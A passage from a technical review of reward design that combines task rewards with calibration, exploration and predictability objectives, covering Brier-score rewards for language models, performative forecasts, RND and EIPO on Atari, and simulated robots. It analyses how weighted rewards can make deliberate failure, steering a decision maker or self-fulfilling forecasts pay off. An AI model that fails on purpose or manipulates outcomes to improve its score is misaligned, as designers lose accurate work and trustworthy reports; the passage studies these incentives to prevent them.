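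Tan and colleagues also give a recipe for constructing every reward that passes. It starts from a quiz proposed by Adam Kalai and colleagues, which pays 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Someone with a probability p of being correct should answer if p is above t and abstain if it is below. Now imagine that the model enters many such quizzes at once, each with its own t, and that stating a confidence c means answering in all those with t below c and abstaining in the rest. If the quizzes with threshold t carry weight w(t), the total rewards are

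f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt and g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) t/(1 − t) dt

Every weakly non-hackable reward has this form, plus a fixed amount for correct answers and an equal or smaller one for wrong answers. Answering in a quiz earns (p − t)/(1 − t) on average, which grows with p, and abstaining always earns 0. A lower p therefore never increases the average reward a model can earn from any quiz, or from their sum.

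Damani and colleagues' reward corresponds to w(t) = 2(1 − t), which puts the most weight on lenient quizzes. If all quizzes have equal weight, the reward is c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The penalty for a wrong answer then grows without limit as confidence approaches 1, but the reward is still non-hackable, so an unbounded penalty is not a problem in itself. The logarithmic score fails because its penalty is also unbounded for *correct* answers at low confidence.

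Rewards that pass the test can still differ in how they penalize misjudged confidence. If p = 0.7, the Brier score at k = 1 penalizes reports of 0.9 and 0.5 equally, by 0.04. The reward with equal weights penalizes a report of 0.9 by 0.13 and a report of 0.5 by only 0.05, so a model that is unsure of its own success rate does better to understate it.

For designers who want a model to abstain when its chances are poor, Tan and colleagues start from a non-hackable reward and subtract f(t) for correct answers and g(t) for wrong ones. With the Brier score, abstaining is better when the model's confidence p is below 2t, not below t as they present it. This is because an honest attempt has an expected reward of (p − t)², while an abstention that counts as a wrong answer at confidence 0 receives t². A designer who wants the model to abstain below 30 per cent confidence should therefore set t to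 0.15, and one who sets it to 0.5 will get attempts only where the model is certain.

### An accuracy floor

A designer could instead minimise the Brier score subject to a minimum accuracy. With multiplier m on accuracy, an honest attempt at a question contributes

m p − p(1 − p) = p (p − (1 − m))

An attempt beats deliberate failure only if p exceeds 1 − m. This is the same as the weighted sum with k = 1/m, except that the floor determines the weight.

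For example, a model might face 300 questions, with a 90 per cent chance of success on 100 of them, 60 per cent on another 100 and 30 per cent on the rest. Its best attainable accuracy is 60 per cent. Giving up on a question with success probability p lowers the expected total Brier score by p(1 − p) and the expected number of correct answers by p, so the score falls by 1 − p per correct answer lost. This reduction is 0.7 for the hard questions, 0.4 for the medium ones and 0.1 for the easy ones. If the accuracy floor is below 60 per cent, the optimal policy therefore gives up on the hardest questions first.

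| Accuracy floor | Hard questions attempted | Expected correct answers | Mean Brier score | Multiplier m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | all | 180 | 0.18 | 0.7 or more |
| 55% | half | 165 | 0.145 | 0.7 |
| 50% | none | 150 | 0.11 | 0.4 to 0.7 |

A given amount of slack lets the model abandon more questions when the questions are harder. If the model had only a 3 per cent chance on each hard question, it could abandon all 100 and lose three correct answers, or one percentage point of accuracy. A designer who watches only the overall accuracy would probably attribute that drop to noise.

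If the floor is set at the best attainable accuracy, the model can't give up correct answers for a better Brier score, but the designer has to estimate that accuracy. The obvious estimate is the accuracy of a model trained on correctness alone, which is too low if that model was undertrained. Even a correct estimate goes out of date when the model improves during training, because the model can then meet a fixed floor while using its new ability to improve its Brier score instead of giving more correct answers. Chen and colleagues' method of training a reference policy alongside the main one would address this, but it requires training two models.

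Overestimating is less harmful. If the floor cannot be met, the multiplier keeps rising, and once it passes 1, failing deliberately never increases the model's reward. Reporting honest confidence remains optimal for each answer, but the Brier score then makes up so little of the reward that the model may learn calibration slowly.

The reverse arrangement, which maximises accuracy subject to a limit on the Brier score, is riskier. In the example, a model that tries its best and forecasts honestly has a mean Brier score of 0.18. If the designer requires 0.15 or lower and the model cannot become more capable, it can comply only by failing on purpose. Its best option is to give up on about 43 of the hard questions, which loses 13 correct answers. A limit on the calibration gap would not force this, since an honest model has no gap however hard the questions are. But a model could meet a limit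 on the average gap by stating 60 per cent for every question, which would not help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

### When the action changes what the agent forecasts

The theorem for k = 1 depends on the agent forecasting the same event that earns the task reward, which is a special feature of question answering. The only outcomes without uncertainty are then certain failure and certain success, and the latter is also best for the task.

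Now let an agent choose between two options. Option A pays 1 with a probability of 0.6 and otherwise nothing. Option B pays 0.5 for certain. The agent also forecasts whether its choice will pay out, and the designer subtracts k times the Brier score. With honest forecasts the expected rewards are

A: 0.6 − 0.24k

B: 0.5

A is better at the task, but B scores higher for any k above 0.1/0.24, or about 0.42. At k = 1, which is safe in question answering, A scores 0.36 and B scores 0.5. With the logarithmic score, B scores higher at any weight above 0.15. Question answering has no counterpart to B, whose reward is intermediate but certain, because an answer that is certain to get less than the maximum reward gets zero.

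Constraints have the same effect here as before. A floor of 0.6 on the task return forces the agent to choose A. A floor of 0.55 lets it choose B half the time. If the designer instead caps the expected Brier score at 0.1, the agent can choose A in at most 42 per cent of cases.

Many practical tasks look more like this choice than like a quiz. An agent that forecasts its delivery times can make them more predictable by taking a slow route with no traffic lights, and one that forecasts its costs can do the same by buying from an expensive supplier with fixed prices. The same problem arises in human organisations. In *Predicting your own effort*, Bacon, Chen and colleagues study a worker who forecasts when a task will be finished and also decides how hard to work on it. Rewarding only the forecast could lead the worker to promise a late date and then slow down to meet it. They characterise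 a family of scoring rules under which the worker does best by reporting truthfully and working at full effort. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) point out that a company's internal prediction market on whether a product will be released successfully may reward sabotage. They characterise the proper scoring rules that avoid such incentives and find that these rules involve overpaying the forecasters.

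### Forecasts that steer someone else's decision

The same conflict arises if the agent only forecasts and somebody else acts. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give a traffic example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. If jams on Route A are hard to predict, a forecaster can falsely predict a terrible jam there. Drivers then switch to Route B, so nobody finds out that the forecast for Route A was false, and the forecaster earns a good score because traffic on Route B is easy to predict.

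They also give a numerical version, adapted from Othman and Sandholm. One action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25, and a decision maker takes whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, its expected Brier score is 0.25. If it instead claims that the first action has a 0.2 probability of success, the decision maker takes the second, and the expected Brier score improves to 0.19. The forecast for the action taken is accurate, but the chance of success has halved.

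Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule prevents this in general. Under the Brier score, a correct forecast of a coin toss scores worse than a slightly wrong forecast of a near certainty. A decision procedure can therefore pick the hard-to-predict action after every correct forecast and the easy one after some wrong forecasts. The forecaster then scores best by misreporting even the probability for the action that the decision maker takes. The proof allows for decision procedures that few people would adopt, so it rules out a universal guarantee but may not describe a typical case.

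If the decision maker takes the action with the highest forecast utility, the designer can avoid this problem by paying the forecaster the resulting utility plus a small amount of a proper score. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study which payments lead an expert to recommend the best action and forecast its outcome honestly. Boeken and colleagues credit them with showing that the utility payment makes honesty optimal, though not uniquely so, because many inaccurate forecasts lead to the same action. The added score breaks these ties. It is safe if the score runs from 0 to 1 and its weight is smaller than the utility gap between any two actions.

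For options A and B the gap is 0.1, so this theorem guarantees a weight just below 0.1. The actual limit is 0.42, because their expected Brier scores differ by 0.24 rather than the full range of 1. Like the earlier bound D/B, the guarantee shrinks towards zero when many actions are nearly equivalent.

Another repair is to stop charging the agent for uncertainty it cannot avoid. The expected Brier score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), and only the first term measures honesty. Boeken and colleagues estimate that term from repeated outcomes. If an action has been taken n times with success rate s, the estimate is

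(s − c)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

The expected value of this estimate is exactly (c − p)² for any n of at least 2. An honest agent therefore has an expected penalty of 0 whether it chooses A or B, so its choice depends only on the task reward, at any weight. Single estimates are noisy and can be negative. For example, four successes in eight tries at a confidence of 0.5 give −0.036.

To apply this to a language model, a designer could sample several responses to the same question and use their success rate as s, but this would reward confidence that matches the model's average success on the question. If the model can distinguish its good attempts from its bad ones, it should state a different confidence for each attempt, and this score would discourage that.

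Boeken and colleagues also discuss a method by Chen and others that divides each score by the probability of the action taken. A forecast for an action taken 1 per cent of the time then counts 100 times as much when it is tested, so steering the decision no longer changes the expected total score. The method requires the decision maker to take every action occasionally, including bad ones, and the rare large scores make learning noisy.

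Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* instead has several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, in which one can gain only what the others lose. If the forecasters are equally well informed, an easily predicted action helps them all by the same amount, so none of them gains by steering the decision maker towards it.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast can also alter the probability it describes without anyone choosing between actions. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast is alarming. In the paper's model, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are fixed points, meaning that publishing one makes the probability of a run equal to the forecast. The expected Brier score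 is 0.24 at 60 per cent and 0.09 at both 10 and 90 per cent. A forecaster that minimises this score therefore has no reason to prefer the 10 per cent forecast, which leaves the bank probably safe, to the 90 per cent forecast, which makes a run likely.

Even a single fixed point need not be the best report. Suppose the true probability after a forecast c is 0.3 + 0.5c. The only fixed point is 0.6, with an expected Brier score of 0.24. The expected score for a general c is 0.3 − 0.1c, so the best report is 1, which raises the true probability to 0.8 and lowers the score to 0.2, even though the forecaster claims certainty and is wrong one time in five. The error is much smaller when the forecast has less influence. If the true probability is 0.48 + 0.2c, the best report is about 0.63 and the true probability is 0.61.

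Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under fairly mild assumptions the optimal report is almost never a fixed point, and that the error is at most proportional to the forecast's influence. For two outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as desired, but the stakes must vary exponentially across the range of probabilities, which would make a model learn some probabilities far better than others. No proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for three or more outcomes. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and random linear influence, the average distance between the optimal report and the true probabilities was 0.10. This shows that sizeable errors are possible, but not how common they are in practice. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) also finds that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class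 of rules that prevents this in a model with two outcomes and audits.

Oesterheld and colleagues also suggest changing the training procedure instead of the score. At each step, the designer improves the forecast against the current outcome probabilities, ignoring the forecast's effect on them. Training therefore doesn't reward the forecaster for changing the outcome, and when the process converges, it reaches a fixed point.

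A designer can treat actions in the same way, by letting the prediction score train the forecast but not the choice it describes. Damani and colleagues test a baseline in which the Brier score updates only the part of the response that analyses and states the confidence, while the answer comes from earlier training on correctness. Training one part can still influence the other through shared parameters, but the reward no longer gives an incentive for wrong answers. An agent trained this way would choose option A over option B because A's task return is 0.6 and B's is 0.5, then learn to forecast the outcome of A.

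## Experiments in games and simulated robots

Unlike self-forecasts, an exploration bonus has no exact safe weight, because it shrinks as the agent learns, at a rate that depends on where the agent goes. Researchers therefore train agents with and without a bonus and compare their task returns, usually on Atari video games.

### How a novelty bonus helps and distracts

Burda and colleagues introduced random network distillation (RND), which rewards the agent for reaching states where a predictor network fails to match a fixed random target network. They list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong. The predictor may have been trained on little similar data, the outcome may be random, the predictor may lack information or capacity, or its training may not have found the best fit. Only the first indicates novelty. RND rules out randomness by keeping the target network fixed, and rules out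 a lack of capacity by using a target that the predictor could in principle copy. The last cause remains, so an observation that is hard to fit can keep producing a bonus after it has stopped being new.

Burda and colleagues first trained agents on the bonus alone in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which rewards can lie hundreds of steps apart. The agents had no access to the score but still found more than half of the rooms. Some reached 6,700 points, because getting into new rooms requires keys and other objects that also score. They did not keep scoring at that level, because picking up a key earned almost no bonus once it had become routine, and the agents received no other reward for it. The bonus also spiked when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy, events that a designer is unlikely to want to reward for their own sake.

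The two rewards also had to be treated differently at the end of a game. The bonus worked best when its return continued past "game over", because an agent whose future bonus ends with the game becomes too cautious to try risky passages. If the score's return also continued, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die, and repeat this forever. Burda and colleagues therefore ended the score's return with each game but let the bonus's return continue. The network estimated the two returns separately, and the algorithm added the estimates. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

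The success of exploration bonuses in *Montezuma's Revenge* did not carry over to other games. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) tested several bonuses with the same learning algorithm for 200 million frames of play each. The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent earns no bonus and takes a random action with a small probability ε. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the baseline did poorly, while agents with bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points. In the other games that researchers consider hard to explore, the bonuses brought no visible advantage, and in *Gravitar* the baseline clearly did better.

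Ali Taïga and colleagues tested a bonus that rewarded states the agent had rarely visited, according to a learned estimate. It had reached 5,000 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but it did worse than the baseline in every easier game they tested except *Seaquest*. RND matched the baseline there but did not beat it. The team had tuned the bonuses only on *Montezuma's Revenge*, so part of the harm may come from using one game's weight in another. They also used RND's bonus without the separate returns, so their results are weaker evidence about the full method.

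### Holding the task return to a learned reference

Chen and colleagues built a small test from their example of a distracting corridor. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every time step it spends at a goal near the top of a map, and it sees only the 25 squares around it. Objects in the bottom corridor move to random places at the start of each episode, so the agent keeps seeing new arrangements there and the RND bonus never fades. RND's fixed target network does not prevent this, because each new arrangement is a new input. Over five runs, the agent with the bonus scored worse than one trained on the task reward alone.

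Their constrained method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), trains a mixed policy on both rewards and a task-only policy as its reference. With a multiplier α on the constraint, the mixed policy trains on the reward

(1 + α) r₀ + r₁

where r₁ is the bonus. The algorithm alternates between two stages:

1. The task-only policy plays, and the algorithm uses its experience to improve the mixed policy. When improvement stops, α rises if the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, and falls if it earns more.
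2. The mixed policy plays, and the algorithm uses its experience to improve the task-only policy, again until improvement stops.

The second stage lets the task-only policy learn from places that only a curious agent would reach. In the corridor test, α fell for the first half-million steps, which gave the bonus more influence. It levelled off as the agent found the goal, then rose after about a million steps. EIPO did better than RND and slightly better than training on the task alone, possibly because some task-only runs never found the goal.

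Replacing the true optimum with a learned policy weakens the guarantee considerably. The practical constraint only requires the mixed policy to match a second policy, which may itself be poor, rather than to achieve the best attainable task return. If both policies are stuck, the constraint is still satisfied. The second policy is also not an independent benchmark, because it learns from the mixed policy's experience, shares most of its network, and is compared with it using a formula for the gap in returns that assumes the two behave similarly. If the bonus harmed both policies equally, α would not change.

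EIPO also cannot switch the bonus off, because the bonus's weight relative to the task reward is 1/(1 + α), which never reaches zero. This mattered when Chen and colleagues tried a different bonus, based on errors in predicting the next observation. In *Kaboom!*, the screen flashes bright colours when the agent dies, so this bonus rewarded dying. Training with the bonus therefore did worse than training on the task reward alone, and EIPO narrowed that gap. In *Enduro*, where the bonus and the task conflicted more sharply, EIPO still did poorly.

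### Results in 61 Atari games

The main experiment covered 61 games, with at least five training runs of each method on each game. Most runs lasted about 49 million frames, and those in *Montezuma's Revenge* lasted twice as long. Chen and colleagues used the same bonus weight throughout. They compared pairs of methods by the probability that a run of one scores higher than a run of the other, counting ties as half.

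RND had a probability of 0.49 of beating task-only training (95 per cent confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52), so its bonus helped about as often as it hurt. EIPO had a probability of 0.65 of beating task-only training (0.62 to 0.67), and 0.59 of beating a version of RND whose bonus faded on a fixed schedule. In most games α rose during training, but in *Carnival* it fell towards the end, at the same time as the score jumped, so no single schedule would suit both cases.

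The table lists the mean scores in individual games behind these figures. It also includes a version of RND that rescales the task reward by a running measure of its spread, because EIPO builds on that version.

| Game | Task reward only | RND | RND, task reward rescaled | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,485 |
| *James Bond* | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 15,352 |
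| *Elevator Action* | 45,704 | 9,778 | 12,121 | 48,303 |
| *Gopher* | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 4,929 |
| *Asterix* | 14,313 | 14,113 | 16,873 | 12,472 |

The paper's main examples are *Montezuma's Revenge*, where task-only training makes no progress, and *James Bond*, where adding the bonus lowers the score by 70 per cent. EIPO does well in both. But rescaling the task reward restored the *James Bond* score without any constraint. Separately, raising the bonus weight until the two rewards were about equal in size also improved that score substantially. A larger bonus should have lowered the score further if the agent had simply been seeking novelty instead of points, so the drop probably has more to do with how the algorithm handled rewards of very different sizes. *Elevator Action* is a better example of what the constraint adds, since rescaling barely helped there and EIPO recovered the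 whole loss.

EIPO's mean score was below that of task-only training in about a dozen games. Most of these gaps were small, and with so few runs some must be noise, but EIPO scored 14 per cent lower in *Amidar* and 13 per cent lower in *Asterix*. EIPO also lost some of the bonus's benefits. In the 30 games where RND beat task-only training, the median ratio to the task-only score was 1.22 for RND and 1.13 for EIPO. EIPO's mean ratio was higher, at 436 against RND's 385, but nearly all of both figures comes from dividing by the task-only score of 0.2 in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

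Chen and colleagues also tested a method that, like EIPO, trains two policies and keeps them similar, but without the constraint that they earn equal task return. Compared with task-only training, it did no better than the rescaled version of RND, and it scored 0 in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Similarity between the policies therefore does not explain EIPO's results.

### Later work on exploration bonuses

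*Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that designers still typically fix the weight on an intrinsic reward and tune it by hand, although the best value may vary between tasks, stages of training and even states. It proposes adjusting the weight automatically. *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) tuned the weight by hand, with a single training run per candidate value. It warns that an agent neglects its task if the weight is too high. In the survival game *Crafter*, with the same intrinsic reward, the best weight was 0.005 for one learning algorithm and 0.001 for another.

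Other researchers change the bonus itself. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a bonus with the noisy-TV problem may not fade as the agent learns, and that a persistent bonus can pull the final policy away from the task optimum. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) modifies RND by drawing the target network's output from a normal distribution, which makes it possible to analyse how the bonus converges. A bonus that vanishes should eventually stop pulling the agent away from a task-optimal policy, but it may already have steered training into a poor policy from which the agent doesn't recover.

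*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) corrects the bonus so that it cannot change which action is best. Potential-based shaping achieves this only for rewards of a special form, which most prediction objectives lack. The 2025 method compares each action's estimated value under the task reward with its value under the combined reward, and adjusts the bonus where the two would favour different actions. Under the paper's assumptions, a policy that has converged on the adjusted reward is optimal for the task. The proof applies to converged policies, but the agents in the Atari results above may not have converged when they stopped learning. In September 2026, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still described the existing objectives as having characteristic failure modes, and suggested combining objectives that might offset one another's failures.

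### Rewarding robots for predictable movement

A reward for predictability has a more lasting effect than a novelty bonus because it does not fade as the agent learns. Jarne Ornia and colleagues subtract k times the entropy rate from the task return. They tested five values of k on three simulated walking robots, training ten agents for each robot and value of k and running each agent 50 times. They estimated the entropy rate as the average logarithm of the squared error that a learned model makes in predicting the robot's next state. A drop of 1 in this estimate means the typical squared error shrinks by a factor of about 2.7. The table gives results for agents that always took their average action.

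| k | Ant: task return | Ant: entropy rate | Walker: task return | Walker: entropy rate | Half Cheetah: task return | Half Cheetah: entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,014 | 0.52 | 3,145 | 0.74 | 5,192 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 3,185 | 0.27 | 3,414 | −0.16 | 5,116 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 2,634 | −0.41 | 2,279 | −0.20 | 5,342 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 1,612 | −4.77 | 1,794 | −1.51 | 5,687 | −0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1,218 | −6.44 | 1,212 | −1.98 | 4,463 | −0.97 |

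At k = 0.05 all three robots became more predictable with no clear loss of task return. At k = 0.5 the four-legged Ant had lost 60 per cent of its task return, and the model's typical squared error had shrunk about a thousandfold. The Ant's episodes grew from 808 steps to 986, so it was falling over less often. The standard version of this task gives a reward of 1 per step for staying upright, and the Ant was receiving only about 1.2 per step, so it had probably almost stopped walking. The Half Cheetah cannot fall over and gets no reward for standing still, which may be why it kept most of its return.

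The Ant's entropy rate fell by more than 4 between k = 0.1 and k = 0.25, far more than in any other step. It varied most between runs at k = 0.25, as one would expect if some agents had already switched to a nearly motionless policy while others were still walking. Such a switch would match the theory of weighted sums, which predicts a jump from one corner of the Pareto front to the next. On the simulated highway, the agents seem to have made a similar switch at a lower weight. Their speed fell from 5.62 to 5.11 at k = 0.1, and a further tenfold increase in k reduced it only to 5.05.

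Agents can also make their surroundings more predictable. In one grid world, moving obstacles lay between the agent and its goal, and the agent could use a switch to stop them for a small reward penalty. Agents trained on the task alone dodged the obstacles without using the switch, while agents with the entropy term consistently stopped the obstacles first. In another grid world, part of the floor was slippery and spun the agent round with a probability of 0.35. Agents with the entropy term took the dry path, while the others crossed the slippery floor. In both cases, agents gave up little reward for predictability because a safe alternative was available.

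Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding high-entropy policies may keep an agent from learning the best behaviour, and they do not claim that every application needs predictability. They also mention that other multi-objective methods could replace the weighted sum. They compared their approach with robust predictable control, an older method that caps how much information about the state a policy may use. Tightening the cap from 5 bits to 2 reduced the Ant's return from 5,640 to 2,084 but hardly changed its entropy rate, the measure of predictability used here.

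### Predictable actions and better scores

*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* reports a more favourable result. Its method adds a term to the task reward at every step:

r₀ + α log q(aₜ | zₜ, zₜ₊₁, aₜ₋₁)

Here q is the probability that a learned model gives to the action aₜ, given the previous action and encoded versions of the current and *next* states. The term is high when the action fits a regular pattern. It does not measure whether a bystander could predict the action beforehand, because a bystander would not yet have seen the next state.

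On six simulated locomotion tasks, with 20 runs each, the method scored higher on average than the same kind of agent without its added term. The humanoid's walking score rose from 317 to 479 and the hopper's standing score from 683 to 920, while two other tasks improved only slightly. The trained robots were also more robust to changes in their bodies. With 1.5 times the usual mass, they kept 80 per cent of their score, compared with 73 per cent for the baseline.

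The weight was 0.00001 in five of the tasks and 0.0001 in the sixth. Even if log q were −100, the smaller weight would subtract only 0.001 from the reward at each step, while the reward in most of the tasks can reach 1 per step. A term that small can hardly change which policy is best, so it probably helped the agents learn.

The paper also tested heavier weights on the sixth task, which uses a two-legged walker. At a weight of 0.01, a hundred times the one used for the scores, the recorded movements compressed to half their former file size. The paper does not give task scores for that setting, so it does not show how much the extra regularity reduced performance. It gives poker as an example of a task that predictability would harm.

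The paper's comparison with two rival methods suggests that a preference for simplicity can also impair walking. On the humanoid task, a method that rewards compressible action sequences scored 1 and robust predictable control scored 53, while the agent with no preference for simplicity scored 317. The paper attributes the first method's low score to a predictor that ignores the robot's state, and the second's to using too little information about the state. The designers of a competing method ran these tests, so the rivals may not have had ideal settings.

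Predictability may fit better with tasks that require agents to coordinate. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that adding auxiliary tasks to the reward led to high-performing policies in cooperative environments. A teammate who can anticipate an agent's actions can help it, so the prediction objective can also improve performance on the task.

### A threshold on task success

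None of these predictability experiments required a minimum task return. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) set such a minimum and, subject to it, minimised the effort or electrical power that a robot uses. Futoma and colleagues proposed the same arrangement for predictive models, but Bohez and colleagues actually adjusted the multiplier during training.

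The first experiments required an average reward of at least 0.9 per step, out of a maximum of 1. A simulated humanoid that had to stand earned 0.96 and used 80 per cent less effort than one trained with the task's usual fixed penalty. When the humanoid had to walk, effort fell by only 27 per cent, and the task reward dropped from 0.96 to 0.87 because walking more slowly saves effort. In the second half of each episode, when the humanoid was already moving, its reward was 0.903, barely above the threshold. A designer should therefore set the threshold at the desired performance, not the minimum tolerable one.

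Bohez and colleagues compared their method directly with fixed weights on a simulated four-legged robot. The robot was rewarded for forward speed and penalized for using motor power and for hitting itself with its legs. With fixed weights, they tried both a reward that grew with speed without limit and one that stopped growing at the target speed.

| Penalty weight | Speed with unlimited reward (m/s) | Speed with a target of 0.5 m/s | Penalty with a target of 0.5 m/s (watts) |
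|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0 | 0 | 61 |
| 0.001 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 251 |
| 0.0003 | 1.24 | 0.63 | 333 |
| 0.0001 | 1.24 | 0.76 | 808 |
| Set by the constraint | not tested | 0.55 | 143 |

With no cap on the reward, the robot either stood still or ran to the end of the course before time was up. None of the four weights produced a moderate speed. Capping the reward at the target helped, but most of the robots still ran too fast, because a margin above the target kept brief slowdowns from reducing their reward. The constrained robot came closer to the target and received a much smaller penalty.

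A fixed weight could work well for a particular target speed. With a target of 0.1 metres per second, the weight of 0.001 brought the robot within 0.01 of the target with a penalty of 104 watts, compared with 127 for the constrained robot. With the same weight, the robot overshot a target of 0.5 by 0.13, so a designer would have to retune the weight for each speed.

When the constraint used a single multiplier, the robot swung between walking too slowly and too fast during training. Using a separate multiplier for each state reduced the swings. Bohez and colleagues also trained one policy to follow any target speed up to 0.5, but the learned trade-off did not extend to speeds outside that range. With a target of 0.6, the robot fell short by 0.04, and its penalty more than doubled compared with a target of 0.5 because longer strides made its legs collide.

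### Prediction losses on a shared network

A prediction objective can also train an agent's network without entering its reward. Suppose the made-up courier robot passes its camera images through shared layers with parameters φ. One output, with parameters ψ, chooses the robot's actions, and another, with parameters χ, forecasts where pedestrians will go. Training minimises

L_task(φ, ψ) + c L_pred(φ, χ)

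where L_task is low when the policy earns a high task return, L_pred is the forecasting error and c is a weight. The robot earns nothing for accurate forecasts, so it has no incentive to avoid crowds whose movements are hard to predict. If the network could do both jobs perfectly, the best policy would be the same for every c.

Real networks have limited capacity and learn in small steps. Each update to φ combines the two losses, and a change that improves the forecasts may damage features that the policy relies on. With a large c, the shared layers may come to represent whatever is easiest to forecast, as the two-state model in the tiger problem represented the irrelevant number. A larger network or separate networks would remove this interference, but neither would help if the reward itself favoured a worse policy.

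The experiments in this area give only limited evidence of how large the effect is. EIPO's two policies share their image-processing layers to save memory, and Chen and colleagues warn that improving one policy might impede the other. As a precaution, rather than in response to a measured problem, they add a term to each update that maintains the policy not being improved.

In a more direct comparison, Burda and colleagues tested whether a network benefits from predicting the returns from score and bonus separately. They expected it to, because the separate predictions provide an additional training signal. But when both returns ended with the game, a network that predicted only their sum did slightly better.

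Trajectory-entropy learning adds the log q term to the reward and also uses the term's gradient to train the encoder that provides the policy's state representation. An agent without the term lacks both, so comparing the two agents doesn't reveal which of these uses raised the scores. Because the term's weight was so small, it would be informative to test an agent that keeps the encoder training but drops the term from the reward.

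### What simulated tasks cannot show

The score defines the task in an Atari game, but the task reward for a delivery robot or a car only approximates what people want from it, so a fall in measured task return might be an improvement by the standards of the people it serves. Games and simulators also let agents fail millions of times while researchers find out what behavior a bonus rewards, whereas a physical robot that earned a bonus for unfamiliar kinds of crash would soon be destroyed.

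Only a learned model, with access to joint angles and velocities, had to predict the "predictable" robots. It may find a rapid, repetitive gait easy to forecast when a pedestrian would not. The simulated highway also did not test how people would react to a predictable car. Drivers who learn that a car never overtakes may cut in front of it, which would change its task return.

Bohez and colleagues also tested their method on a physical robot arm. The arm had to move a cube to a target, with obstacles in the way, while keeping the cube visible to a camera at least 95 per cent of the time. Training focused only on visibility for the first 200 steps, then shifted until reaching the target made up about 80 per cent of the combined objective. The arm learned to follow the edges of obstacles and to turn its wrist towards the camera. The experiment shows that the method runs on real hardware, but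 the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout training. The arm could also satisfy both objectives almost fully, so the experiment doesn't test how the method performs when the robot has to give up much of one objective to satisfy the other.

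## Experiments with language models that report their confidence

When a language model forecasts whether its own answer is right, a safe weight for the forecast is known from theory before training. With a Brier score weighted at 1 or less, a worse answer never receives a higher reward than a better one. Researchers have trained models with weights on both sides of that limit. The results mostly agree with the theory, but one group found that even a safe weight lowered accuracy.

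### Adding a Brier score to correctness

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The model reasoned in writing, answered, analysed what might be wrong with the answer and stated a confidence. Its reward was correctness minus the Brier score. They trained a second copy on correctness alone, and it stated a confidence only when tested.

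The comparison was repeated on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The mathematics results are averages over three test sets. The HotpotQA test used 1,000 questions, each with both relevant paragraphs present.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
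| Correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 |
| Warm-up, then correctness minus Brier score | not tested | not tested | 72.2% | 0.08 |

To compute the calibration error, the researchers sort answers into ten bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The 0.9-point accuracy difference on HotpotQA is well within the margin of error, about 3 points for each model.

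The model trained on correctness alone reported confidences between 0.9 and 1 for nearly all its answers, so they did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model trained with the Brier score used the whole range, and its confidences were useful but far from reliable. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

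Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty too, and its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The other model's error rose only to 0.09 when they told it to skip the analysis.

On six datasets outside the training material, the model trained with the Brier score was slightly more accurate than the overconfident model, at 56.2 per cent against 53.9, and nearly all of that gain came from two mathematics sets. Its average calibration error was also lower, at 0.21 against 0.46. On CommonsenseQA, however, its calibration error was higher, at 0.30 against 0.09. Both models answered about 91 per cent of those questions correctly, which leaves little room for overconfidence on average, so the Brier-trained model's stated confidence must have been far too low. The overconfident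 model looked well calibrated on this dataset only because the questions were easy.

The warm-up in the table was meant to improve the model's analyses of its uncertainty in mathematics. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned to imitate 500 worked examples with analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Calibration improved, but accuracy on other subjects was 43.8 per cent, compared with 52.5 per cent when the model was rewarded for correctness alone and 50.9 per cent with the Brier reward and no warm-up.

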